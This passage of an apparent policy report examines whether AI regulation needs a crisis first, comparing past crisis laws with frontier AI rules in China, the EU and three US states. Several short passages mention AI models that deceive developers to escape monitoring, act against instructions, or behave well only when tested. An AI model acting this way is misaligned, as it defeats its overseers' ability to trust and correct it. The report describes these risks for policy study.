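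No comprehensive federal data-security statute followed. Members of Congress had introduced such bills for more than a decade, but they disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether consumers should be able to sue. The party in control of Congress and the White House also wanted less regulation. In October 2017, seven weeks after the announcement, the Senate voted to cancel a rule that would have made it easier for consumers to bring class actions against financial companies.

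Congress did pass one modest measure, which gave people the right to freeze their credit records for free. A freeze makes it harder for a thief to borrow in their name. The measure was part of the May 2018 law that loosened bank rules. Federal agencies and state governments also used their existing powers to reach a settlement with Equifax in 2019 worth at least $575 million.

The Colonial Pipeline attack killed nobody, yet an incident-reporting law followed it, so the absence of deaths does not by itself make the Equifax breach too mild to test the theory. The attack was also easier to see. Drivers found petrol stations empty, whereas a stolen Social Security number leaves no visible trace, and few Equifax victims could connect a loss to the breach. The theft of a frontier AI model's files would probably be closer to the Equifax breach, with little for the public to see.

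### Would a crisis produce global AI rules?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue in a March 2026 Chatham House paper that global AI rules may have to wait for a crisis. They suggest it might begin with a failure of financial systems, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. They do not want a crisis, and they say past ones have not reliably produced good governance, but they think the countries and companies that prepare for one will shape what follows.

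The argument draws on three past crises. In 2007–08, the collapse of the American market for risky mortgages spread through banks around the world. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals before an independent researcher stopped its spread by registering a domain name. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million.

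The paper identifies four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance:

- framing, meaning whether people see the event as a shared threat or an isolated failure;
- legitimate authority, meaning that someone can take quick decisions that others accept;
- existing institutions, such as legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures through which to act;
- aligned incentives, meaning that enough of the powerful parties want the reform to last.

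The table applies these factors to the three cases, using Chatham House's account of each.

| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Officials understood how the panic spread | A technical failure with a fairly simple fix | Disputed origins and politicised expertise |
| Legitimate authority | Central banks and finance ministries | Britain's cyber security centre, but no international body | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers |
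| Existing institutions | Several, including the G20 group of large economies | National ones only | Weak ones |
| Aligned incentives | All major economies suffered at once | Random harm, but brief | Competition for vaccines and mutual blame |
| International result | Basel III and the Financial Stability Board | Minimal | Little that lasted |

Only one of the three crises led to substantial international rules, so a global crisis does not guarantee them. The paper also describes how officials in 2008 used bodies they already had, which makes it plausible that existing institutions matter.

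The three cases cannot show that a crisis is necessary, because all of them are crises. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was adopted without a crisis, though it was weak.

Three cases also cannot show which of the four factors mattered. If each factor is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them. In 2008 every factor was favourable, and during COVID-19 almost none were, so the result would look the same if only one factor mattered. Knowing that governments dealt with a crisis well also makes it easier to judge that the crisis had clear framing and legitimate authority. In a stronger test, researchers would score many crises on the four factors without knowing what rules followed.

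The financial crisis led to Basel III, which is also weaker than a treaty. It sets standards for how much capital banks should hold, but these have no legal force in a country until that country adopts them. The COVID-19 record is slightly better than the paper suggests, since members of the World Health Organization revised their binding health regulations in 2024 and adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025. But Wilkinson and colleagues note that important parts of the agreement are missing or non-binding, including those on sharing vaccines.

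According to the paper, a crisis would probably produce the best results if it hurt all the major powers equally. An AI failure might hurt some more than others. If an American company's model damaged Chinese infrastructure, for example, each government might blame the other, and the aftermath could resemble that of COVID-19 more than that of the 2008 financial crisis.

### Romano against Coffee

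Law professors Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia both accept that major financial reforms tend to follow crashes. Romano worries that bad rules will remain in force, while Coffee worries about losing good ones.

Romano calls Sarbanes-Oxley emergency legislation. Congress passed it with little debate, during a media frenzy and a falling stock market, and Republicans who disliked the bill thought it too dangerous to oppose. She argues that the law was worse because legislators ignored available evidence. The act requires the committee that oversees a listed company's audit to consist entirely of independent directors. Romano reviewed sixteen studies of such committees. Ten found that full independence improved neither performance nor the honesty of accounts, one gave inconsistent results, and five were favourable, though three of those had serious flaws in their methods. A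 few studies suggested that financial expertise on the committee mattered more, but the act only requires companies to disclose whether they have it.

In her later work on financial regulation, Romano added that hasty laws are hard to correct, because the American system gives opponents of any change many chances to block it. She also argues, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, that the 2010 bank reform has been costly to implement because of its political origins. She proposes that every law passed in an emergency require a later review.

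In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) starts from Olson's argument that small, organised groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. He argues that a crash briefly reverses this, because public anger lets a political entrepreneur organise investors who would otherwise remain passive. Once the anger fades, the financial industry regains its advantage. Regulators write weaker rules, enforcement slackens, and eventually the legislature cuts back the law itself. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes but says that lawmakers usually remove them quickly. He thinks that if legislators waited for a calm moment to write a better law, the industry would probably stop them from passing it.

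In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) traces the pattern back to 1720, when shares in Britain's South Sea Company crashed and, he writes, a furious Parliament banned people from forming companies without official permission. The example does not fit, because Parliament passed the ban, known as the Bubble Act, in June 1720, months before the crash, and Coffee notes that the company supported it to limit competition. The American laws that followed the crash of 1929 fit his account better, though they lasted about half a century before Congress and regulators substantially loosened them.

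#### Sarbanes-Oxley

The later history of Sarbanes-Oxley supports parts of both arguments. One section required auditors to report on a company's internal controls, and regulators turned this into a full audit that was very expensive for small companies. The regulators relaxed their standard within a few years, and in 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies, which is the kind of quick correction Coffee describes.

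But when John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in 2014, they found the act almost intact after a decade, which fits Romano's view that crisis laws are hard to undo. They also found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, although the research could not establish that the act was the cause, and that nobody could yet say whether its total benefits exceeded its costs. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, had already reached a similar view. He conceded that the drafting was uneven but thought the act had improved how companies were run. Romano's evidence therefore shows that Congress chose some remedies badly, but not that the whole law failed.

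#### Dodd-Frank and the 2018 rollback

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, almost two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The delay allowed extensive hearings, so the law was less of a panic measure than Sarbanes-Oxley. Coffee's best evidence comes from what happened after it passed. He writes that most observers thought bonuses had encouraged bankers to take excessive risks before the crash. The act required regulators to restrict such pay, and six agencies had to agree on the rules. They published a proposal in 2011 and a revised one in 2016, but by 2018 they had adopted neither.

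The act also placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. Coffee accepts that this threshold was probably too low. In May 2018 Congress voted to raise it in stages to $250 billion, which freed about two dozen banks from the stricter supervision. Coffee objected that Countrywide, the largest American lender of the riskiest mortgages before the crash, had been in the size range that Congress was deregulating.

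The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 partly supported his objection. The bank had about $209 billion in assets and failed after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the 2018 changes, and how the Fed applied them, had weakened its supervision. The old rules might not have saved the bank, since its managers had taken obvious risks with rising interest rates and supervisors had noticed problems without forcing them to act. Still, Congress had raised the threshold further than it needed to to correct an error.

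Coffee thinks Dodd-Frank eroded faster than the laws of the 1930s because few voters understand it. People remember a fraudster but feel nothing about the exact size at which a bank needs extra supervision. AI laws that depend on computing thresholds and test procedures would be at least as obscure. Coffee also found that Europe was slower than the United States to pass reforms and to undo them, partly because no single party can take control of the European Union. The EU's reported retreat on AI safety suggests that this gives reforms only limited protection.

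#### The Patriot Act

President Bush signed the USA Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Only one senator had voted against it. The act made it easier for investigators to tap phones, obtain business records and share intelligence with prosecutors. According to gabsherm, its core came from earlier surveillance proposals that had lacked political support.

The act included a version of the safeguard that Romano recommends. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. After a short extension, Congress made fourteen permanent in March 2006. One of the other two, section 215, let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. From 2006 the National Security Agency used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this only in 2013, when the contractor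 Edward Snowden leaked documents. A government privacy board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let section 215 lapse in 2020.

Romano's argument fits this history fairly well. Legislators acted in haste, gave an agency a power whose main use few of them foresaw, and took fourteen years to correct the problem. The expiry dates helped by forcing Congress to vote, but Congress could not review the evidence properly while the programme was secret. Parts of the act were more defensible, such as those that removed barriers between intelligence officers and criminal investigators.

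Coffee's curve does not fit the Patriot Act, and Olson's logic may explain why. Dodd-Frank imposed costs on banks, which had the money and motivation to fight it for years. The Patriot Act burdened the general public, while the agencies that benefited were well organised and wanted to keep their powers. Crisis laws are therefore likely to erode when they restrain a powerful industry and to last when they give the state more power. After an AI disaster, duties on developers could fade while new surveillance powers remained.

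### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* that the American government expanded during each world war and the Depression, then shrank, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. He called this the ratchet effect. Agencies defend their new budgets, businesses adapt to the new rules, and the public gets used to a larger government. Higgs drew partly on Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman, who had found a similar pattern in British public spending.

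Legal powers can last longer than budgets. In 1917, during the First World War, Congress gave the president control over financial dealings with enemy countries. President Roosevelt used the same law to close every US bank in March 1933, when the country was at peace. President Carter declared a national emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and his successors have renewed it every year for more than four decades, long after the hostages came home.

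The ratchet is not universal. The American government ended most rationing and price controls, which were a daily nuisance to voters, soon after the Second World War. Government also grew in peacetime for other reasons, such as pensions, so it is hard to calculate how much of its present size is due to crises.

Higgs regarded the ratchet as a threat to liberty, but powers that outlast one crisis can also speed up the response to a later one. The quick pipeline orders of 2021, for example, relied on the aviation security act of 2001. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report on their most powerful models. Whether a lasting power is useful or dangerous depends on how precisely legislators define it, and they seldom have time to be precise in an emergency.

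### Disasters that teach nothing

Enough people survived every past disaster to debate the law afterwards, so the historical record cannot show whether reacting after a crisis would work for a threat to human survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that societies cannot manage such a threat by trial and error, because the first serious error would leave nobody to learn from it.

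Learning from lesser disasters can also come too late, if the damage is permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious AI incident has a one in ten chance of causing irreversible catastrophe. Nobody knows the real figure. A government that needs one incident before it acts has a 90 percent chance of being able to recover from it. If it needs three, as it might if repeated incidents lead to legislation more reliably than single ones, the chance that it can recover from all of them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent. If the resulting law addresses the wrong cause and legislators need three more incidents to correct it, the chance of recovering from all six falls to 53 percent.

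Lawmakers often address the wrong cause. Dodd-Frank's Volcker rule limits how banks can bet on securities for their own profit, but Coffee admits that such trading did not cause the 2008 crash. He still defends the rule, arguing that crashes come from unexpected directions. The disputes over COVID-19 were worse, because governments could not agree on where the virus came from.

An AI disaster could be similarly hard to explain. If a model shut down a power grid, investigators would have to find out whether a criminal had directed it, a company had configured it badly or the model had acted against its instructions. Each cause would need a different remedy, since better control over customers would do little to stop a model that disobeys its developer. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's records, and the developer would have a strong interest in what the investigators concluded.

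The United States created a body for a similar task in 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together officials and private experts to investigate major cyberattacks and publish what had gone wrong. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were still investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks.

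## Which frontier AI rules came before any serious incident, and how long did they take?

By early July 2026, China, the European Union and three American states had enacted binding rules for frontier AI without waiting for an AI disaster. China took four months to go from its first public draft to rules in force. The EU took more than four years to place duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and it could not fine them for another year.

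### China

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China, but not to organisations that use a model only internally.

In China, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). To pass, the provider must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable. If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases,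 suspend the service. Older data and cybersecurity laws also allow fines.

China could move this fast partly because an agency wrote the rules without needing a legislative vote, and partly because the government saw an immediate threat to its control over information. The rules came early and gave officials real power over releases, but Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and security problems and does little about catastrophes. An April 2025 standard lists 31 categories of risk to test for, and a government framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but both are only recommendations. An October 2025 update to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

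### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and placing duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or checking people at borders. During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, the EU's term for foundation models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties start later, in stages.

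Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations.

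A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show they comply. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code covers four dangers: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must report within two days any incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They must also define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass it.

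The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so for the first year a developer could break them without risking a fine from the Commission. It can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

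Most of the high-risk duties were also due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The regulation delaying them entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows. The official reason was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the rules were not ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

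The EU took 39 months to turn the AI Act proposal into law and eight months to postpone part of it. The delay concerns uses of AI rather than frontier models as such, though it does support the complaint that Europe is retreating. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that nothing already in force was rolled back. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the package that included the delay also gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, a larger enforcement role.

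The package also banned AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators added this ban after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026. They acted within months on a harm the public had already seen but postponed rules against harms that had yet to occur, which gives some support to the view that governments only react after a crisis.

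### California's veto and second attempt

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have needed the ability to turn off any model they controlled, and the attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. A new state board would have overseen the developers.

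The legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill because it selected models by their size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he asked a group of experts for the report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote.

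Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must:

- publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
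- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The act also protects employees who report serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

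Newsom had rejected a bill that picked out models by computing power, and a year later he signed one, SB 53, that does the same. SB 53 required much less of companies, which probably mattered more to him than the threshold did. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals included a "kill switch" for some systems and outside audits. Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and limiting some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The new law partly addresses Newsom's complaint by requiring a state department to recommend every year whether to update the definitions of the models and companies it covers.

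### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, introduced in March 2025, was tougher at first. The version that passed the legislature that June barred large developers from releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on 19 December, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

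The rewritten law, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, largely follows California's and drops the ban on unsafe releases. It also delays the start from March 2026 to 1 January 2027. New York is stricter than California in a few ways. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office within the state's financial regulator will administer the law and can write further rules, including extra reporting duties.

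Illinois copied much of this and added independent audits. Its bill, SB 315, began in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory lending. The Senate replaced the whole text with AI rules before passing it on 21 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill cleared the legislature eight days later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. From 2028, every large developer must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance each year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

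The audit requirement depends on auditors who may be hard to find. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the legislator Didech defended it by pointing to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large accounting companies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence from AI companies. Legislators had already delayed the requirement from 2027 to 2028, which gives the profession some time to grow.

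### Attempts to block the state laws

These state laws might never have taken effect. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate tried to tie a similar moratorium to federal broadband funding, but Republican governors and state officials objected, as did child-safety groups. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Its supporters then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, but failed that December.

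On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told other agencies to look for ways to withhold federal money from states whose laws they considered burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and Zhang and colleagues note that the state laws generally stand unless Congress acts. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois act less than seven months after it. The threat may still have made legislators more cautious, but New York's rewrite also had other causes, including lobbying and Hochul's own objections.

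Companies' main argument for pre-emption is that fifty different laws would be unworkable. Lawyers who advise them disagree about how far that applies to frontier AI. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because developers will operate in all three. The texts of the laws support the second view, since they use the same computing threshold, the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit.

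All three state laws let a developer meet at least the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. Illinois will approve a standard only if it also requires independent audits. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

### What the laws control

The table compares the five sets of rules. For the three states, the penalties come from the texts of the laws.

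| Rules | From proposal to binding duties | Whom they bind | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Express power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | April to August 2023 (4 months) | Providers of public generative AI services | Registration and a security assessment before release | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2025 (51 months), enforcement from August 2026 (63 months) | Companies supplying these models in the EU | Documentation, and for the most powerful models testing and risk reduction | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Yes, from August 2026 |
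| California, SB 53 | January 2025 to January 2026 (12 months) | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | A published safety plan and incident reports | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 to January 2027 (22 months) | Same as California | Same, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | May 2026 to January 2028 (19 months), registration from January 2027 | Same as California | Same, plus registration and a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

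The Illinois period starts with the Senate's vote on the AI text. Counting from the original lending bill would nearly double it.

These rules show that governments can make law without a disaster to prompt them. The drug and aviation acts described earlier each followed a deadly event by less than a year, but nothing comparable preceded any of these rules. Families had blamed chatbots for several suicides by the time Newsom signed SB 53, but California dealt with that problem in a separate law on companion chatbots. ChatGPT's popularity clearly pushed governments to act.

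The texts of the American laws largely support the pessimist's objection that they are weak. Legislators in California and New York acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. The laws now require them to, which makes it harder for a company to abandon its plan quietly, and they allow fines if it breaks the plan. But the company decides what the plan contains. Even the Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own plan, not whether the model is safe. These rules resemble the American ban on CFC sprays, which was easy to pass because many manufacturers had already switched to alternatives.

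The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the highest penalty for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million, or 0.005 percent of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. New York also prohibits large developers from operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

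The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's files, or a loss of control over a model, only if it kills or injures someone or contributes to a catastrophe. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. Without such harm, a developer has to report an incident only if a model deceives it to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. So an incident like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably need reporting only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in this way. These laws therefore let companies keep many warnings private before anyone is hurt, when the warnings are most useful.

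The quarterly reports on internal use are more promising, because a state can learn from them about a dangerous model before the public has access to it. But no official in the three states has express authority to stop a model because of such a report. The federal government did suspend a model, Fable 5, in June 2026, even though it had no frontier AI statute.

None of the rules on biological weapons clearly meets the strict test of being in time. In May 2025, Anthropic's testing could no longer rule out that its AI would give dangerous biological help. The EU's duties began less than three months later, but nobody could enforce them until August 2026. California's law took effect seven months after the tests. Both sets of rules are still early for harms that depend on more capable models.

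### How far AI moves while a law is pending

If a member of Congress introduced a frontier AI bill in July 2026 and its duties first bound developers in January 2029, the process would take 30 months. That is longer than any of the state laws took, but not unusually slow. It would be much faster than the American cyber incident-reporting rule, which was still unfinished more than four years after Congress passed the law requiring it.

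One way to estimate how much AI could change in that time is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, usually reports it for a 50 percent success rate. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, it grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings:

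- with a doubling every four months, 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 doublings, or about 180-fold growth;
- with a doubling every seven months, 30 ÷ 7 = 4.3 doublings, or about 20-fold growth.

The slower rate is roughly METR's long-run trend since 2019, while recent estimates are nearer the faster one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates about four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found 89 days for models since 2024. At that rate, growth over 30 months would be about 1,200-fold, so the result depends heavily on the assumed rate.

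The EU's experience provides a check on these projections. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, while the European Parliament was still drafting its version of the AI Act. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, or about 60-fold in 29 months. A later correction lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, which could reduce the growth to about 50-fold. Both results fall between the two projections.

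The projections become less reliable at longer horizons. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A 16-hour horizon would reach about eight weeks of full-time work after 20-fold growth, and nearly a year and a half after 180-fold growth. Nobody has a test that could confirm either figure, and the trend could slow before then if computing power or training methods improve more slowly.

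Even an accurate time horizon does not measure risk, so a horizon 180 times as long does not make a model 180 times as dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a program can usually check the result. Making a pathogen also takes laboratory skill and materials, which the tasks do not test. A model that succeeds half the time may be useful to a criminal who can try repeatedly but useless for an attack that has to work the first time. Risk also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and whether defenders use it too. The calculation does show that legislators in July 2026 would be writing rules for models that nobody had yet tested.

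By the same calculation, the state laws look quick. In the 12 months California took, growth would be about eightfold at the faster rate and a little over threefold at the slower one. In New York's 22 months, it would be about 45-fold and ninefold. Much of New York's extra time came from rewriting the law and postponing its start, not from difficulty in passing it.

### Do rules written by outcome age more slowly?

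Supporters of regulation reply that a good law can name the outcome to avoid and leave the method to the developer, so it does not have to predict the technology. California's definition of catastrophic risk, with its thresholds for deaths and losses, will make as much sense in 2029 as it did in 2025. The threshold of 10^26 calculations will probably become outdated sooner, because developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power. California's legislators expected this and wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

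The AI Act shows the limits of general wording. The Commission's 2021 proposal avoided tying its duties to one type of technology and based most of them on a system's intended purpose. But a model that can write code, screen job applicants and answer medical questions has no single purpose. A small company that adapted such a model for hiring would have had to meet the duties without being able to inspect how the developer trained it, while the developer might have had none.

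EU member states agreed a position that covered general-purpose AI in December 2022, and Parliament adopted stronger rules for foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties, which nearly prevented a deal. Negotiators agreed on the current rules in December 2023. The original proposal's wording was broad enough to last, but it placed the duties on the wrong companies, which became clear within two years.

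The EU's slowness helped here, because the AI Act was still pending when ChatGPT appeared and legislators could add a chapter to it. If the EU had finished the Act in 2022, legislators would have had to amend it. The Omnibus amended the Act in only eight months, but it mostly gave companies more time, and a law adding new duties would have faced more opposition.

The final Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks of any kind, and it lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold without a new statute. This flexibility should help the rules last, but it did not make them take effect sooner. The duties began 26 months after Parliament's vote in June 2023, and enforcement began nearly 38 months after it.

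Broad wording also leaves more for a regulator or court to decide, such as whether a developer has done enough to reduce a risk. Those judgments require expert staff, whom governments find hard to recruit. Hochul complained that companies could not tell what the first RAISE Act required. The three state laws avoid this problem by letting each developer write its own plan. They will therefore still apply to models far more advanced than those of 2026, but will require little more on safety than each developer has chosen to promise.

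## What have official AI threat assessments said, and what did governments do?

While American states were passing laws on frontier AI, national governments mostly commissioned threat assessments, which are official or expert judgements of how likely and severe a danger is. Five major ones appeared between November 2023 and November 2026. Governments often responded within days, but usually with an institute, a summit or a voluntary pledge. Britain, the clearest example, built the best-funded state body for testing AI models but gave it no legal powers.

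### From Bletchley to New Delhi

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories, who included the United States and China, accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but took on no legally enforceable duties.

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the next day. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced it a week earlier, so the declaration did not prompt the launch. According to the government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. In May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will test its models and at what level of risk it would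 stop developing or releasing one.

The Bletchley summit also led to a regular scientific review. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the first full International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts produced in January 2025. The report found that experts disagreed widely about how likely humans were to lose control of AI, and it made no policy recommendations. When leaders met in Paris twelve days after its publication, Vice President JD Vance told them that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. One of Britain's objections was that the text did too little about national security, so its refusal was not a rejection of the report's findings.

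That same week, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, warned that some models could detect when someone was testing them, so a model might behave well in a test and differently afterwards. It also found that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. About two weeks after the report came out, governments met in New Delhi and agreed on a declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI and whose commitments were voluntary.

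### A report and an order in Washington

The most drastic recommendations came from *Defense in Depth* (2024), a report on the risks of advanced AI that the US State Department hired Gladstone AI, a small American company, to produce in late 2022. After speaking to more than 200 people, the company concluded that the most advanced systems could, in the worst case, threaten human survival. It proposed that Congress make it illegal to train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and that a new agency license models below that limit.

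The State Department did not endorse the report, and Congress had enacted neither proposal by late 2026. A legislator could take the danger seriously and still reject the proposed ban, because it would have outlawed a class of future models on evidence that came largely from interviews.

The United States briefly had a binding reporting duty. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, how they protected the model's files, and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but did not finish it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no statute replaced the reporting duty.

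The US government kept its own testing institute but gives it little money. The institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (2026). The British institute's budget is about eight times as large, or roughly $80 million. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so it spends around forty times as much per resident. An Anthropic-backed committee spent more on one candidate in a Manhattan primary than the American institute receives in a year. The American institute's head left in July 2026, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

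The US government could suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic, as an American company, is subject to US powers. The British institute cannot order any developer to do anything, although it has a larger budget.

### Britain's promised bill

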